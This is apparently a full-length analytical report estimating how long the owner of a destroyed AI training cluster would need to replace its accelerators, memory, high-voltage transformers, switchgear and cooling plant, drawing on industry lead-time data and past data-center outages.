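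Only one of the four estimates held, and it was for switching to equipment that already worked. At OVHcloud, Daejeon and AWS, where crews had to repair or rebuild, the first public estimates were too short, by a factor of about three in Daejeon and far more for AWS in the Gulf. Four cases are too few to yield a reliable correction factor, and they may overrepresent slow recoveries because accidents with quick ones attract less attention. An owner would still be wise to treat any date given before the damage survey as provisional.

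### Applying the record to a training cluster

None of these sites was a frontier training cluster. Their owners mostly had to replace ordinary servers, and none is known to have waited for a large batch of scarce accelerators. A training cluster also needs liquid cooling and perhaps several high-voltage transformers, so it could take much longer to recover than the sites in Strasbourg or Daejeon did.

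Other differences could make recovery from the loss of an AI cluster faster. AWS could serve its customers from other regions and take its time restoring the Gulf, and OVHcloud could abandon its burnt buildings. A company that had lost its main training site, or a government that saw the site as vital, would have more reason to pay for speed. The owner might also abandon the site and build the replacement cluster elsewhere. The old site's downtime would then have no end date, even if the owner had recovered its lost capacity.

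An estimate specifically for an AI data center appears in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) by Jeremie Harris and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. The security lead at one data center told them that recovering from the loss of a single key component would take six months to a year. This is one person's judgment, but if it is right, recovering from the loss of the whole site would normally take at least as long, because the owner would have to replace that component along with everything else.

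The outage in the UAE has lasted eight months so far, which fits the range, but this is weak evidence for the estimate because repeated attacks and Amazon's own priorities may have lengthened the outage. The estimate also dates from April 2025 or earlier. Some manufacturers' queues are now so long that replacing the same component could take more than a year unless the owner already had a spare or a production slot.

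## Replacing the accelerators

The owner of a destroyed training cluster may need hundreds of thousands of accelerators of one or two types. Many suppliers sell ordinary servers, but a few factories, mostly in East Asia, make nearly all of these accelerators. Still, the accelerators for a one-gigawatt cluster amount to only about six weeks of Nvidia's current output. The owner's wait therefore depends mainly on how many other customers' orders Nvidia delays to fill the owner's.

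### From wafer to working rack

An Nvidia accelerator starts as a blank silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Machines build the circuits layer by layer, which commonly takes three to four months for the most advanced chips. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM takes longer because the manufacturer has to make the memory wafers, then thin, stack and connect the chips.

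Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM in one unit, on top of a small, dense circuit board called a substrate. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Contract manufacturers then mount the finished units on boards, build the boards into racks and test them. At the site, crews connect power and coolant, lay the network cables and run burn-in, a period of heavy test work that exposes weak parts before training starts.

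| Step | Rough time (months) |
|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3 to 4 |
| HBM (at the same time as the wafers) | 5 to 6 |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 |
| Server and rack assembly | about 1 |
| Shipping | up to 0.5 |
| Installation, networking and burn-in | 1 to 2 |

These rough planning figures add up to about 8 to 11 months. In July 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Beijing that making new H20 chips from scratch could take nine months.

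Installation times vary widely, and a cluster's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to install. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia said that the largest cloud companies brought its newest platform, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous platform, Grace Blackwell. Nvidia said that training at the first Colossus site in Memphis began 19 days after the first rack arrived. But the drug company Eli Lilly needed four months to assemble a system of just over 1,000 accelerators, according to Nvidia's sustainability report for fiscal 2026.

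If most steps take the middle of their estimated range, replacing the racks takes 10 months without a queue: 5.5 for HBM, 1.5 for packaging, 1 for rack assembly, 0.5 for shipping and 1.5 for installation. The processor wafers add no time because they are ready before the HBM. If Nvidia had promised its next 12 months of production to other customers (a hypothetical figure), an owner at the back of the queue would have working racks after 22 months, more than half of them spent waiting. If Nvidia instead sent the owner racks that were ready to ship, the first ones could be working in two months.

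Nvidia always has a large number of accelerators partway through production. At the end of July 2026 it held $31.6 billion of inventory, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. This is about 17 weeks of sales if both are valued at cost, although Nvidia had built up some of the stock for the launch of Vera Rubin. The full ten months therefore applies only to accelerators not yet in production.

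### Memory is probably the scarcest part

HBM appears to be the scarcest part of an accelerator in late 2026. CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* (2026) reported that SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026, and that its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030. In October the company told investors that its output of HBM and other working memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). 이 reported in *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다* that customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can supply, and that the company has already agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers.

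"Sold out" slightly overstates SK Hynix's position, because it includes orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts cover only somewhat more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix also benefits when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because they pay more and sign longer contracts. But Nvidia, which pays those prices, is acting as if the shortage is real. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it attributed both increases mainly to memory.

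Other parts are also in short supply. When an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the shortages, he said the entire supply chain was under strain. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was trying to get more components, including wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand for AI chips was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

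Packaging may be less of a problem than memory. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC has told customers it will provide enough CoWoS capacity, and *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that at least 98% of its current large packages pass inspection. But TSMC's capacity is still only a promise, and Nvidia is paying for more elsewhere. *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Hardwareluxx, 2026) lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and a plan to more than triple the capacity that Kinsus, a substrate maker, reserves for Nvidia.

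A shortage of packaging can delay deliveries even when the chips are ready, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* explains. A customer can then wait or switch to another supplier, such as Intel, which offers a competing packaging method called EMIB-T. Switching would probably not help in an emergency, because engineers first have to adapt the product to the new method and test it.

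Because so many parts are in short supply, Nvidia can't make many more accelerators within a few months, whatever the owner of a destroyed cluster pays. The owner has to get accelerators that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

### How many weeks of output a cluster needs

Nvidia's data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or about $6.8 billion a week. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that the company could sell about $40 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, including processors and networking. Dividing one by the other gives

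$$\frac{\$40\text{ billion}}{\$6.8\text{ billion a week}} \approx 6\text{ weeks}$$

The $40 billion figure seems about right. Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment for each generation of accelerators at a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. For the older Blackwell generation, the figure is $25 billion per gigawatt, or less than four weeks of output. This is also close to the rough estimate above of the cost of the accelerators and surrounding equipment at Colossus 2, a site of almost one gigawatt.

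Nvidia's data center revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or about $8.3 billion a week. At that rate, the Vera Rubin figure falls to about five weeks. The owner would get only part of Nvidia's output, so the table shows how long $40 billion of equipment would take to deliver at different shares of that output.

| Share of output diverted to the owner | Weeks at the July quarter's rate | Weeks at the October quarter's rate |
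|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 5 |
| 25% | 23 | 19 |
| 10% | 58 | 48 |
| 5% | 117 | 97 |

The owner needs about five months to replace its accelerators if it gets a quarter of Nvidia's output, and around two years if it gets a twentieth. The power equipment may arrive within those two years. The owner can use the accelerators as they arrive if it has a hall ready for them.

**Existing contracts.** Customers' forecasts in August implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next fiscal year, but the company expected to have supply for growth of only about 70%. It could therefore meet about 85% of demand, and some customers would have gone short even without a strike. (Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November.)

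Amazon Web Services alone is due to install 2 million more Nvidia accelerators over eight quarters, or about 250,000 a quarter. At the density planned for the Ohio campus, about 350,000 accelerators per gigawatt, replacing a one-gigawatt cluster would use up more than four months of Amazon's deliveries. Nvidia would be reluctant to break such a contract. According to Tom's Hardware, it has been absorbing higher component costs to honor the prices in its existing orders. A government priority rating might override those orders, and other customers might sell their places in the queue.

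As with other equipment, the most likely sellers of accelerators are customers whose buildings are behind schedule. Huang said that securing land, power and a building often takes two or three years.

A large owner can also divert its own deliveries. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center equipment in the October quarter. If five companies had split that equally, each would have received about $12 billion. An owner of that size could replace a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems with ten months of its own deliveries, without taking any from other customers. It would regain its earlier capacity but lose ten months of growth.

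**Product mix.** Nvidia's total revenue covers several generations of equipment, and the owner may want only one. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. At that rate, the first $40 billion would take up the entire supply for about 26 weeks. Nvidia expects that supply to grow, which would shorten the wait. An owner in a hurry could buy Blackwell systems instead, which Nvidia was still shipping in much larger quantities.

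The calculation doesn't apply to clusters built with other companies' chips. For example, the New Carlisle campus uses Trainium chips, which Amazon designed. Replacing them would depend on Amazon's own production, or on adapting the software to run on Nvidia's equipment. Both companies' chips need HBM, so changing supplier would not avoid the memory shortage.

**Networking.** The $40 billion includes Nvidia's network switches, but an average week of sales may not include them in the proportion that one very large cluster needs. Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion, which leaves about $20 billion for buildings, power, cooling and other companies' equipment. That equipment includes many of the optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the fibre cables between racks. If the transceivers arrive late, the accelerators can't work together on one training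 run.

A one-gigawatt cluster is still a small part of a year's accelerator production. A favoured owner could plausibly have replacements within about half a year, while one without influence or orders of its own could wait well over a year.

### Salvaging damaged servers

Salvaging accelerators reduces the number the owner has to replace. Because memory is so scarce, salvaged equipment may be worth more to the owner than its market price. How much can be salvaged depends on the kind of damage.

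- **Smoke** leaves conductive soot on circuit boards. Burning cable insulation can also release hydrogen chloride, which forms an acid with moisture and corrodes metal contacts. The damage continues after the fire is out, so crews need to dry the air within hours or days, before they start cleaning.
- **Water** does most harm to servers that are still running, because it causes short circuits. A server that was off when it got wet may survive if technicians clean and dry it before anyone turns it on. Seawater and firefighting foam are harder to deal with because they leave corrosive residues.
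- **Shock** can crack solder joints, loosen connectors and break optical fibres. Some cracks are invisible and cause failures only once the chip heats up. In a liquid-cooled rack, shock can also open small leaks.
- **Sudden power loss** usually leaves accelerators unharmed, although it can corrupt data that the servers were writing at the time. Some older parts may fail when they restart.

Technicians sort the servers by visible damage, test them for residue, and clean and dry those worth saving. They check each machine for electrical faults, then turn it on away from the main cluster. If it starts, they run diagnostic software, count memory errors and repeat the burn-in. They also have to pressure-test the coolant loops and flush out debris, which could block the narrow channels in the cold plates.

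Owners can salvage part of a damaged rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds its 72 accelerators in 18 removable trays of four, so technicians can build a working rack from the good trays of several damaged ones.

Salvaged accelerators must be highly reliable to be reused in training, because one failure can interrupt the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 accelerators, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and most of them came from hardware faults. Salvaged machines that fail more often than Meta's did could slow the run more than they speed it up. An owner might use them for smaller jobs and move healthy accelerators from those jobs to the main run.

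There seems to be no public figure for the share of accelerators an owner can expect to save after a fire or a strike. Insurers pay specialist firms to clean smoke-damaged electronics when that costs less than replacement, and OVHcloud moved usable servers out of its partly burnt building. But ordinary property insurance normally excludes war damage, and manufacturers' warranties normally exclude fire and water damage. The owner of a struck cluster may therefore have to pay for salvage itself and accept the risk of later failures. A planner should leave salvage out of the main estimate until the survey shows how many machines still work.

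### Replacing old accelerators with newer ones

The owner can buy newer accelerators instead of the same model. Each processor at Colossus 2 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so a cluster destroyed after two or three years of use could be replaced by a much smaller one.

Nvidia's headline figures overstate the gain for training. In August it claimed that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, but that figure is for running finished models. When Nvidia launched the platform in January 2026, it claimed that Rubin could train some large models with a quarter as many accelerators as Blackwell. Huang also said that Rubin used about twice as much power as Blackwell. These claims imply about twice as much training per watt, but the real gain may be smaller because manufacturers choose favourable examples.

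If the claims hold, 500 MW of Vera Rubin could replace a gigawatt of Blackwell, and the equipment would cost about $20 billion instead of $25 billion. At the rate of its first quarter, Nvidia would need about 13 weeks of its entire Vera Rubin output to supply it. The Blackwell equipment would take about four weeks of Nvidia's other data center sales. The newer accelerators could therefore arrive later, but they would need only about half the transformer and cooling capacity. If power equipment determines when the cluster can restart, the owner may do better to wait for Vera Rubin.

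The new racks may not work with the power and cooling equipment left in the old halls. A Vera Rubin rack draws more power than its predecessor, so crews may have to replace the cables and power distribution units and supply more coolant to each rack. The hall as a whole may not need more power, since it could hold fewer racks. Nvidia says that the platform can use cooling water at 45°C, which is warm enough for many sites to need little or no cooling from chillers.

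Later generations of accelerators may need bigger changes to the halls. In March 2025 Nvidia presented a future rack that would draw 600 kilowatts, several times as much as the GB200 rack. An owner facing a two-year wait for transformers should therefore design the halls for the accelerators expected to be on sale when the power arrives.

### If chip plants are lost as well

These estimates assume that the chip factories are still working. Nvidia can reallocate its existing production if one cluster is lost. But if a major chip or packaging plant is lost, production falls and every customer may have to wait.

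SK Hynix says that a new memory factory takes at least two years. The company broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026, and it plans to complete the clean room in October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029, according to 황 (2026), in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지*. That is about three years from groundbreaking to mass production, for a plant that will only package memory, using wafers from South Korea.

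TSMC announced its second Arizona factory in December 2022 and at first expected it to start production in 2026. It has finished the building and is installing machines, and production is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). That would be more than four and a half years after the announcement. TSMC might rebuild a destroyed plant faster, since it would already have the land, the designs and a trained workforce. It also has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to 周, and could send some of their machines to the damaged site or open one early to replace the lost output. It is already converting some equipment from an older process to its 3-nanometre process, so existing factories can take over some of each other's work.

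Damaged chip plants have recovered much faster than companies can build new ones. After a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. In March 2021 a fire burned about 600 square metres of a clean room at Renesas's chip plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas restarted production within a month and regained full capacity after about three months. Most of the plant survived in both cases, and no company seems to have rebuilt a leading-edge chip factory after a total loss.

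If the world lost half of its HBM production for two years, accelerator makers would lose roughly a year's output, unless they had stocks or could design chips that needed less memory. Replacing a one-gigawatt cluster takes about six weeks of Nvidia's output. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. These figures make that claim much more plausible for the loss of factories than for the loss of one cluster.

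## Replacing high-voltage transformers

A new Siemens Energy factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, should eventually make 57 large transformers a year, The National Law Review reports. The four 250 MVA units in the Argonne laboratory's 500 MW layout would equal less than four weeks of that output. As with accelerators, one destroyed site needs only a small share of what the industry makes. But while Nvidia can send one customer's racks to another, manufacturers design nearly every high-voltage transformer for a particular substation. In *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation for the US Department of Energy, Pereira (2026) estimates that manufacturers build only about 1.3 units of each design.

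### From the drawing to the site

A high-voltage transformer has two sets of copper windings around a core of thin steel sheets, all inside a tank of oil. Paper and pressed board insulate the windings.

A replacement transformer's design has to match the voltage on each side, the capacity the site needs and the impedance, which is how strongly the transformer opposes the flow of current. If the impedance is too low, a short circuit can produce more current than the switchgear can interrupt. Impedance also determines how transformers running side by side share the load. If a unit with 8% impedance runs beside one of the same size with 12% impedance, the first carries 60% of the load and reaches its limit when the second is at two-thirds of its capacity, so the pair can deliver about 83% of its combined rating. A spare from another substation may therefore work badly even if its voltage is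 right.

| Step | Rough time (months) |
|---|---|
| Design and approval of drawings | 2 to 4 |
| Delivery of core steel, copper, insulation, bushings and tap changer | 3 to 8 |
| Cutting and stacking the core, winding the coils | 2 to 3 |
| Assembly and drying | 1 to 2 |
| Factory tests | 0.5 to 1 |
| Transport | 0.5 to 3 |
| Assembly, oil filling and tests on site | 1 to 2 |

These are planning figures, and the times vary with the design and the factory. They total 9 to 21 months from order to delivery, plus a month or two on site. Roll Call's *Transformers Expose Limits in Securing U.S. Power Grid* (2014) gave roughly similar times, saying that manufacture could take more than a year and shipping from overseas weeks or months.

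Skilled workers wind a transformer's coils by hand, and a factory needs time to train more of them. Once the coils are on the core, the factory heats the assembly under vacuum to dry the paper insulation, which works poorly when damp. Engineers then test the unit at voltages well above normal and with pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, they may have to open the tank and repeat weeks of work. The factory tests all its units in the same bay, so a unit may also have to wait its turn.

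A shortage of parts can also delay production at a factory with enough workers. Transformer Magazine (2026) reports that participants in its industry research most often raised problems with supply chains and lead times, which it considers structural.

The largest transformers weigh 400 tons or more. Crews move them without their oil, on special rail cars or trailers with many axles. They need permits for the route and checks on its bridges. CleanTechnica's *US Hydropower Faces Supply Chain Challenges With Large Power Transformers* (2026) points out that the vehicles may have to cross rough ground. The owner can plan the route and apply for permits while the factory builds the unit, so the paperwork shouldn't add to the wait.

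### What the published lead times measure

Published lead times for transformers range from about one year to more than four. Much of the difference comes from how each source arrived at its figure.

*Making the connection* (2025), by the research company Wood Mackenzie with the trade group American Clean Power, gives average waits from a regular survey of the US market. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives earlier averages. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, on his company's longest waits. Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) quotes an infrastructure specialist at the consultancy PwC on the longest waits in the United States. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives minimum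 figures. Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* gives the newest figure, from a survey of 27 European grid operators by their association, ENTSO-E.

| Date | Source | Transformers covered | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wood Mackenzie | Average | About 50 weeks (12 months) |
| 2024 | Wood Mackenzie | Average | 120 weeks (28 months) |
| April to June 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks (29 months) |
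| April to June 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Generator step-up units, average | 143 weeks (33 months) |
| January 2026 | S&P Global | Hitachi Energy's large units | Up to 40 months |
| May 2026 | Rystad Energy | Most units | Over 12 months |
| May 2026 | Rystad Energy | The largest units | Over 24 months |
| May 2026 | Reuters | Some high-capacity units | Up to 4 years |
| November 2026 | Li | Large units at 245 to 420 kilovolts, Europe | Generally over 36 months |

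(Generator step-up units raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage. Some reports round their average up to 144 weeks.)

Rystad Energy's "over 24 months" and PwC's "up to 4 years" can both be right, since one is a minimum and the other a maximum. Wood Mackenzie's averages are a better guide to the typical wait. They are more than a year old, but Rystad Energy found that lead times have largely stopped growing over the past year, according to Power Peak Digest, so the averages are probably still reasonable estimates.

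Larger transformers generally take longer to arrive. Wood Mackenzie's average for power transformers includes units much smaller than a large data center needs, because it sorts transformers by type and not by voltage. Its range for large units is 80 to 210 weeks (18 to 48 months). According to Power Peak Digest, Rystad Energy found lead times of more than 12 months for units above 20 MVA and more than 24 months above 100 MVA, and in some cases three to six years. In the Argonne laboratory's 500 MW layout, the twenty 50 MVA units could plausibly arrive a year before the four large ones.

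Hitachi Energy's chief executive told S&P Global that the company expands only where orders or long-term agreements already secure the output. A customer without an agreement may therefore be able to buy little even from a new factory. Some technology companies have started ordering transformers themselves. Li reports that Hyosung Heavy Industries, a South Korean manufacturer, won orders worth about $287 million from two such companies in September 2026. Those two companies might be able to divert some of these units to replace destroyed ones.

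If the manufacturing steps take 15 months from order to delivery, the middle of the range above, then about 14 of the 29 months in Wood Mackenzie's average wait would be time in the queue.

### The argument that there is no shortage

*Transformers in 2026*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports that "some brokers" claim there is no real shortage. It quotes only one, Patrick Tarver, who owns a small company that arranges sales between factories and buyers. Tarver says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He blames buyers, whose lists of approved suppliers and layers of management keep unfamiliar manufacturers out, and says talk of scarce materials is exaggerated to raise prices.

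Tarver's figure is closer to Wood Mackenzie's than it looks, because he counts from the approval of drawings rather than from the order. Adding two to four months for design gives 14 to 18 months, and Wood Mackenzie's range for large units starts at 18. The 14 to 18 months is also about as long as the manufacturing steps take without a queue, so Tarver may know factories that have free slots.

There are still too few such factories to meet demand. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* puts the US supply of power transformers 30% short of demand. Daemers (2026), in *Europe's Power Grid Challenge*, reports that the major manufacturers have full order books until the end of the decade. Prices also rose roughly 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026).

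Tarver's case is stronger on pricing. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled, so higher material costs explain only part of the price increase. But manufacturers can raise margins that much because buyers are competing for limited output. Tarver and the manufacturers also have a commercial interest in what they claim, and POWER says his claim is difficult to check.

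If buying habits are the real bottleneck, a determined buyer should be able to avoid the wait. There are three obvious ways to try.

**Refurbished units.** Reuters reports that some developers refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive. A cluster's owner could do the same if it found a unit with suitable voltages and impedance, but few large used units are available. Repairing its own damaged transformers may be a better option. Replacing a bushing, drying the insulation and retesting might take only weeks if a new bushing is in stock, while rewinding the coils can take most of a year. Hitachi Energy's chief executive says that Ukraine has become good at such repairs.

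**Resold production slots.** An engineer at the construction company Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that developers often pay large premiums for slots or buy them well in advance, sometimes without a specific project. This partly supports Tarver, because some of the orders in the queue are for transformers that nobody needs yet. The owner of a destroyed cluster could also buy a slot from a developer that has no site for it yet, without delaying another project.

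The owner could afford to pay a large premium for the transformers. Power Peak Digest gives a price of $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA for recent European orders of 50 to 100 MVA units. At that price, all 24 transformers in the 500 MW layout would cost $60 million to $70 million. The accelerators would cost $20 billion at Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt. Even at three times the price, the transformers would cost only about 1% as much as the accelerators.

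Timing is more of a problem than price. The factory needs a finished design and several months to collect materials before it can start winding. A production slot that opens next month is useless unless the seller's design fits, so the owner should look for one that starts in about six months to a year.

**Standard designs.** If owners used a few common designs, they could swap orders, and factories could build units ahead of demand. In December 2024, the Department of Energy selected nine projects to develop more flexible transformers, with more than $20 million in funding. Pereira's April 2026 presentation still describes the awards as under negotiation. An owner with several sites could standardize sooner by using one design at all of them, if the local grid voltages allow it.

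These options could save some buyers many months, but each depends on finding a unit or slot that fits. The shortage therefore appears to be real, although the owner of a destroyed cluster may be able to avoid more of it than a utility could. Utilities must follow their own rules on standards, testing, cybersecurity and domestic content. A private owner has more freedom over the transformers it owns, but the grid company will still set conditions for the connection and may own the largest units. For example, Reuters reports that LS Electric of South Korea sold the 525-kilovolt transformers for a new data center in the southeastern United States to a utility. LS Electric announced the $312 million contract in November 2025, with delivery between 2027 and 2029, so the first units would arrive at least 13 months after the announcement and the last could take about four years.

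Buying from an unfamiliar manufacturer also adds a risk that the transformer will fail. If it fails its tests after 14 months, the owner might have to start again. But asking brokers and smaller factories for quotations takes little effort, and a planner could do it in the first week after a strike.

### Imports and core steel

Imports made up an estimated 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted by Enlit. An American owner would therefore probably import a replacement, and a war that disrupted shipping could lengthen the wait.

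Domestic factories also depend on imports. Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals make it easy to magnetise in one direction. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes it in the United States. To avoid tariffs on imported steel, transformer manufacturers have turned to buying finished cores from Mexico and Canada. Wood Mackenzie found that core imports now far exceed imports of the steel.

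Core steel does not appear to be the only cause of the delays. A steel shortage would normally push the price up, but in an earlier article also called *Making the connection*, Wood Mackenzie reported that the price of core steel had recently fallen by 60 to 70%. Large transformers still took close to three years. Wood Mackenzie's 2025 survey also lists copper winding wire and a lack of skilled workers as bottlenecks.

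An executive order on foreign-made grid equipment could make some foreign transformers harder to buy. President Trump signed the order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, on 26 August 2026. The Department of Energy can block a purchase if the supplier has ties to a country on a restricted list and the equipment poses an undue risk, but Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421* explains that the order isn't a general ban. It covers transmission equipment at 69 kilovolts and above, including components and software as well as whole transformers.

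The department has to publish detailed rules by 24 December, according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). The rules will show whether the order mainly affects Chinese equipment or reaches other suppliers too. They may also settle whether it applies to a data center's private substation. Until then, an owner who orders a transformer with Chinese parts risks having the government block the purchase after months of work.

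RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid power systems need many of the same scarce components as grid connections, so generating electricity on site does not avoid the shortages. If the destroyed site had its own large power plant, the owner might need generator step-up units, which have a longer average lead time than other power transformers.

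### When new factories open

Manufacturers are adding a lot of production capacity. Rystad Energy expected them to add nearly 200,000 MVA of annual capacity worldwide in 2026, with the largest increase in the United States.

| US factory | Company | Expected start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, North Carolina | Siemens Energy | 2026 (Reuters) or early 2027 (POWER) |
| South Boston, Virginia | Hitachi Energy | 2028 |
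| Mississippi | Hitachi Energy | 2029 |

Hyosung is also expanding its factory in Memphis, and Hitachi Energy is enlarging one in Quebec to nearly triple its output of large transformers. Daemers estimates that new capacity takes three to four years to build, about a year longer than Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate.

The new factories should still help owners who lose a cluster later in the decade. Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortfall in power transformers to shrink from about 7,400 units in 2025 to 1,100 in 2030, partly because developers will build fewer wind and solar farms. It expects the shortfall in substation transformers to shrink less, from about 5,800 to 2,400. The Burns & McDonnell engineer also doubts that the expansions will fully close the gap within five years. European buyers could take some of the new output, since grid operators there plan to add 2,820 power transformers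 by 2035 and expect demand to rise sharply from 2028.

The US government has been slow to plan for the shortage. GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) recommended that the Department of Energy draw up a plan to deal with transformer supply problems. The department described its efforts in a May 2026 letter, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

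### Partial losses at a 500 MW site

A site that loses only some of its transformers may be able to keep most of its computing running. At 1.5 MVA for each megawatt of computing, a 500 MW site needs 750 MVA of working transformers. If $n$ units of rating $r$ (in MVA) survive, the computing load they can support, in megawatts, is

$$L = \min\left(500,\ \frac{n \times r}{1.5}\right)$$

The first row of the table is the Argonne laboratory's layout, with one spare. The other two rows use smaller units and two spares.

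| Rating | Units for full load | Units installed | Load after losing one | After losing two | After losing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MVA | 3 | 4 | 500 MW | 333 MW | 167 MW |
| 125 MVA | 6 | 8 | 500 MW | 500 MW | 417 MW |
| 75 MVA | 10 | 12 | 500 MW | 500 MW | 450 MW |

The allowance of 1.5 MVA appears to include little spare capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 imply a peak draw of about 1.4 MW for each megawatt of computing, or nearly 1.5 MVA in typical conditions. The site might support a little more computing in cool weather, when the chillers work less. Operators can also overload a transformer briefly, but the heat ages its insulation.

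The 500 MW layout also has twenty 50 MVA units downstream of the four large ones, and needs fifteen of them for full load. Whichever group has less capacity left limits the site's load. If the site lost one large unit and eight small ones, the three remaining large units could support 500 MW, but the twelve remaining small ones could support only 400 MW. The site could reach 400 MW only if the switchgear could connect the surviving units to every hall.

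After a total loss, a site regains capacity as each replacement transformer arrives. If the first 250 MVA unit arrives after 24 months and the others follow every two months, then, ignoring installation time, the site can run 167 MW after 24 months, 333 MW after 26 and 500 MW after 28, and has a spare again after 30. An owner who waited for the full set before restarting would lose six months of operation.

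The owner could also rebuild with smaller transformers. Rystad Energy's minimum lead time rises from 12 to 24 months at 100 MVA, so 75 MVA units might arrive a year sooner. But they need more land and switchgear, and the grid company would have to approve the new layout. This works best where the transmission line runs at a moderate voltage, such as 138 kilovolts, because few factories build such small units for the highest voltages. Where smaller units aren't an option, the owner may have to borrow a utility's spare or run part of the site from trailer-mounted transformers until the large units arrive.

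## Replacing switchgear, backup power, cooling plant and buildings

Most of a data center's other equipment arrives sooner than its high-voltage transformers. Buyers in the Americas typically wait six to nine months for chillers, uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) and standard switchgear. Large standby generators take about two years, but a training cluster can run without them if its owner accepts occasional interruptions. Of the items in this section, high-voltage circuit breakers are the most likely to delay a site as long as its transformers do.

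### Lead times and who publishes them

Linesight's *Supply chain* has the broadest recent figures, combining the construction consultancy's own market data with a survey of suppliers from the second quarter of 2026. The National Law Review gives the lead times that one American contractor, Terrapin Construction Group, faced on its 2026 orders. Energy Central, a website for the power industry, quotes an engineering director at a Miami data center developer. Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026* is a dealer's list. Wood Mackenzie's average lead time for high-voltage breakers dates from late 2023, and there seems to be no newer one.

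| Item | Date | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage circuit breakers, average | October to December 2023 | 151 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Low- and medium-voltage switchgear, Americas | 2026 | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Linesight |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, one developer | April 2026 | 40 to 60 weeks | Energy Central |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, one contractor | 2026 | 52 to 80 weeks | The National Law Review |
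| UPSs, Americas | 2026 | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Linesight |
| Large standby generators, Americas | Early 2026 | 100 to 105 weeks | Linesight |
| Diesel generators up to 600 kilowatts | 2026 | 12 to 30 weeks | Global Power Supply |
| Chillers, cooling towers and similar plant, US and Canada | January to March 2026 | 26 to 40 weeks | Linesight |
| Typical US data center, from project approval to running chips | 2026 | About 104 weeks | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

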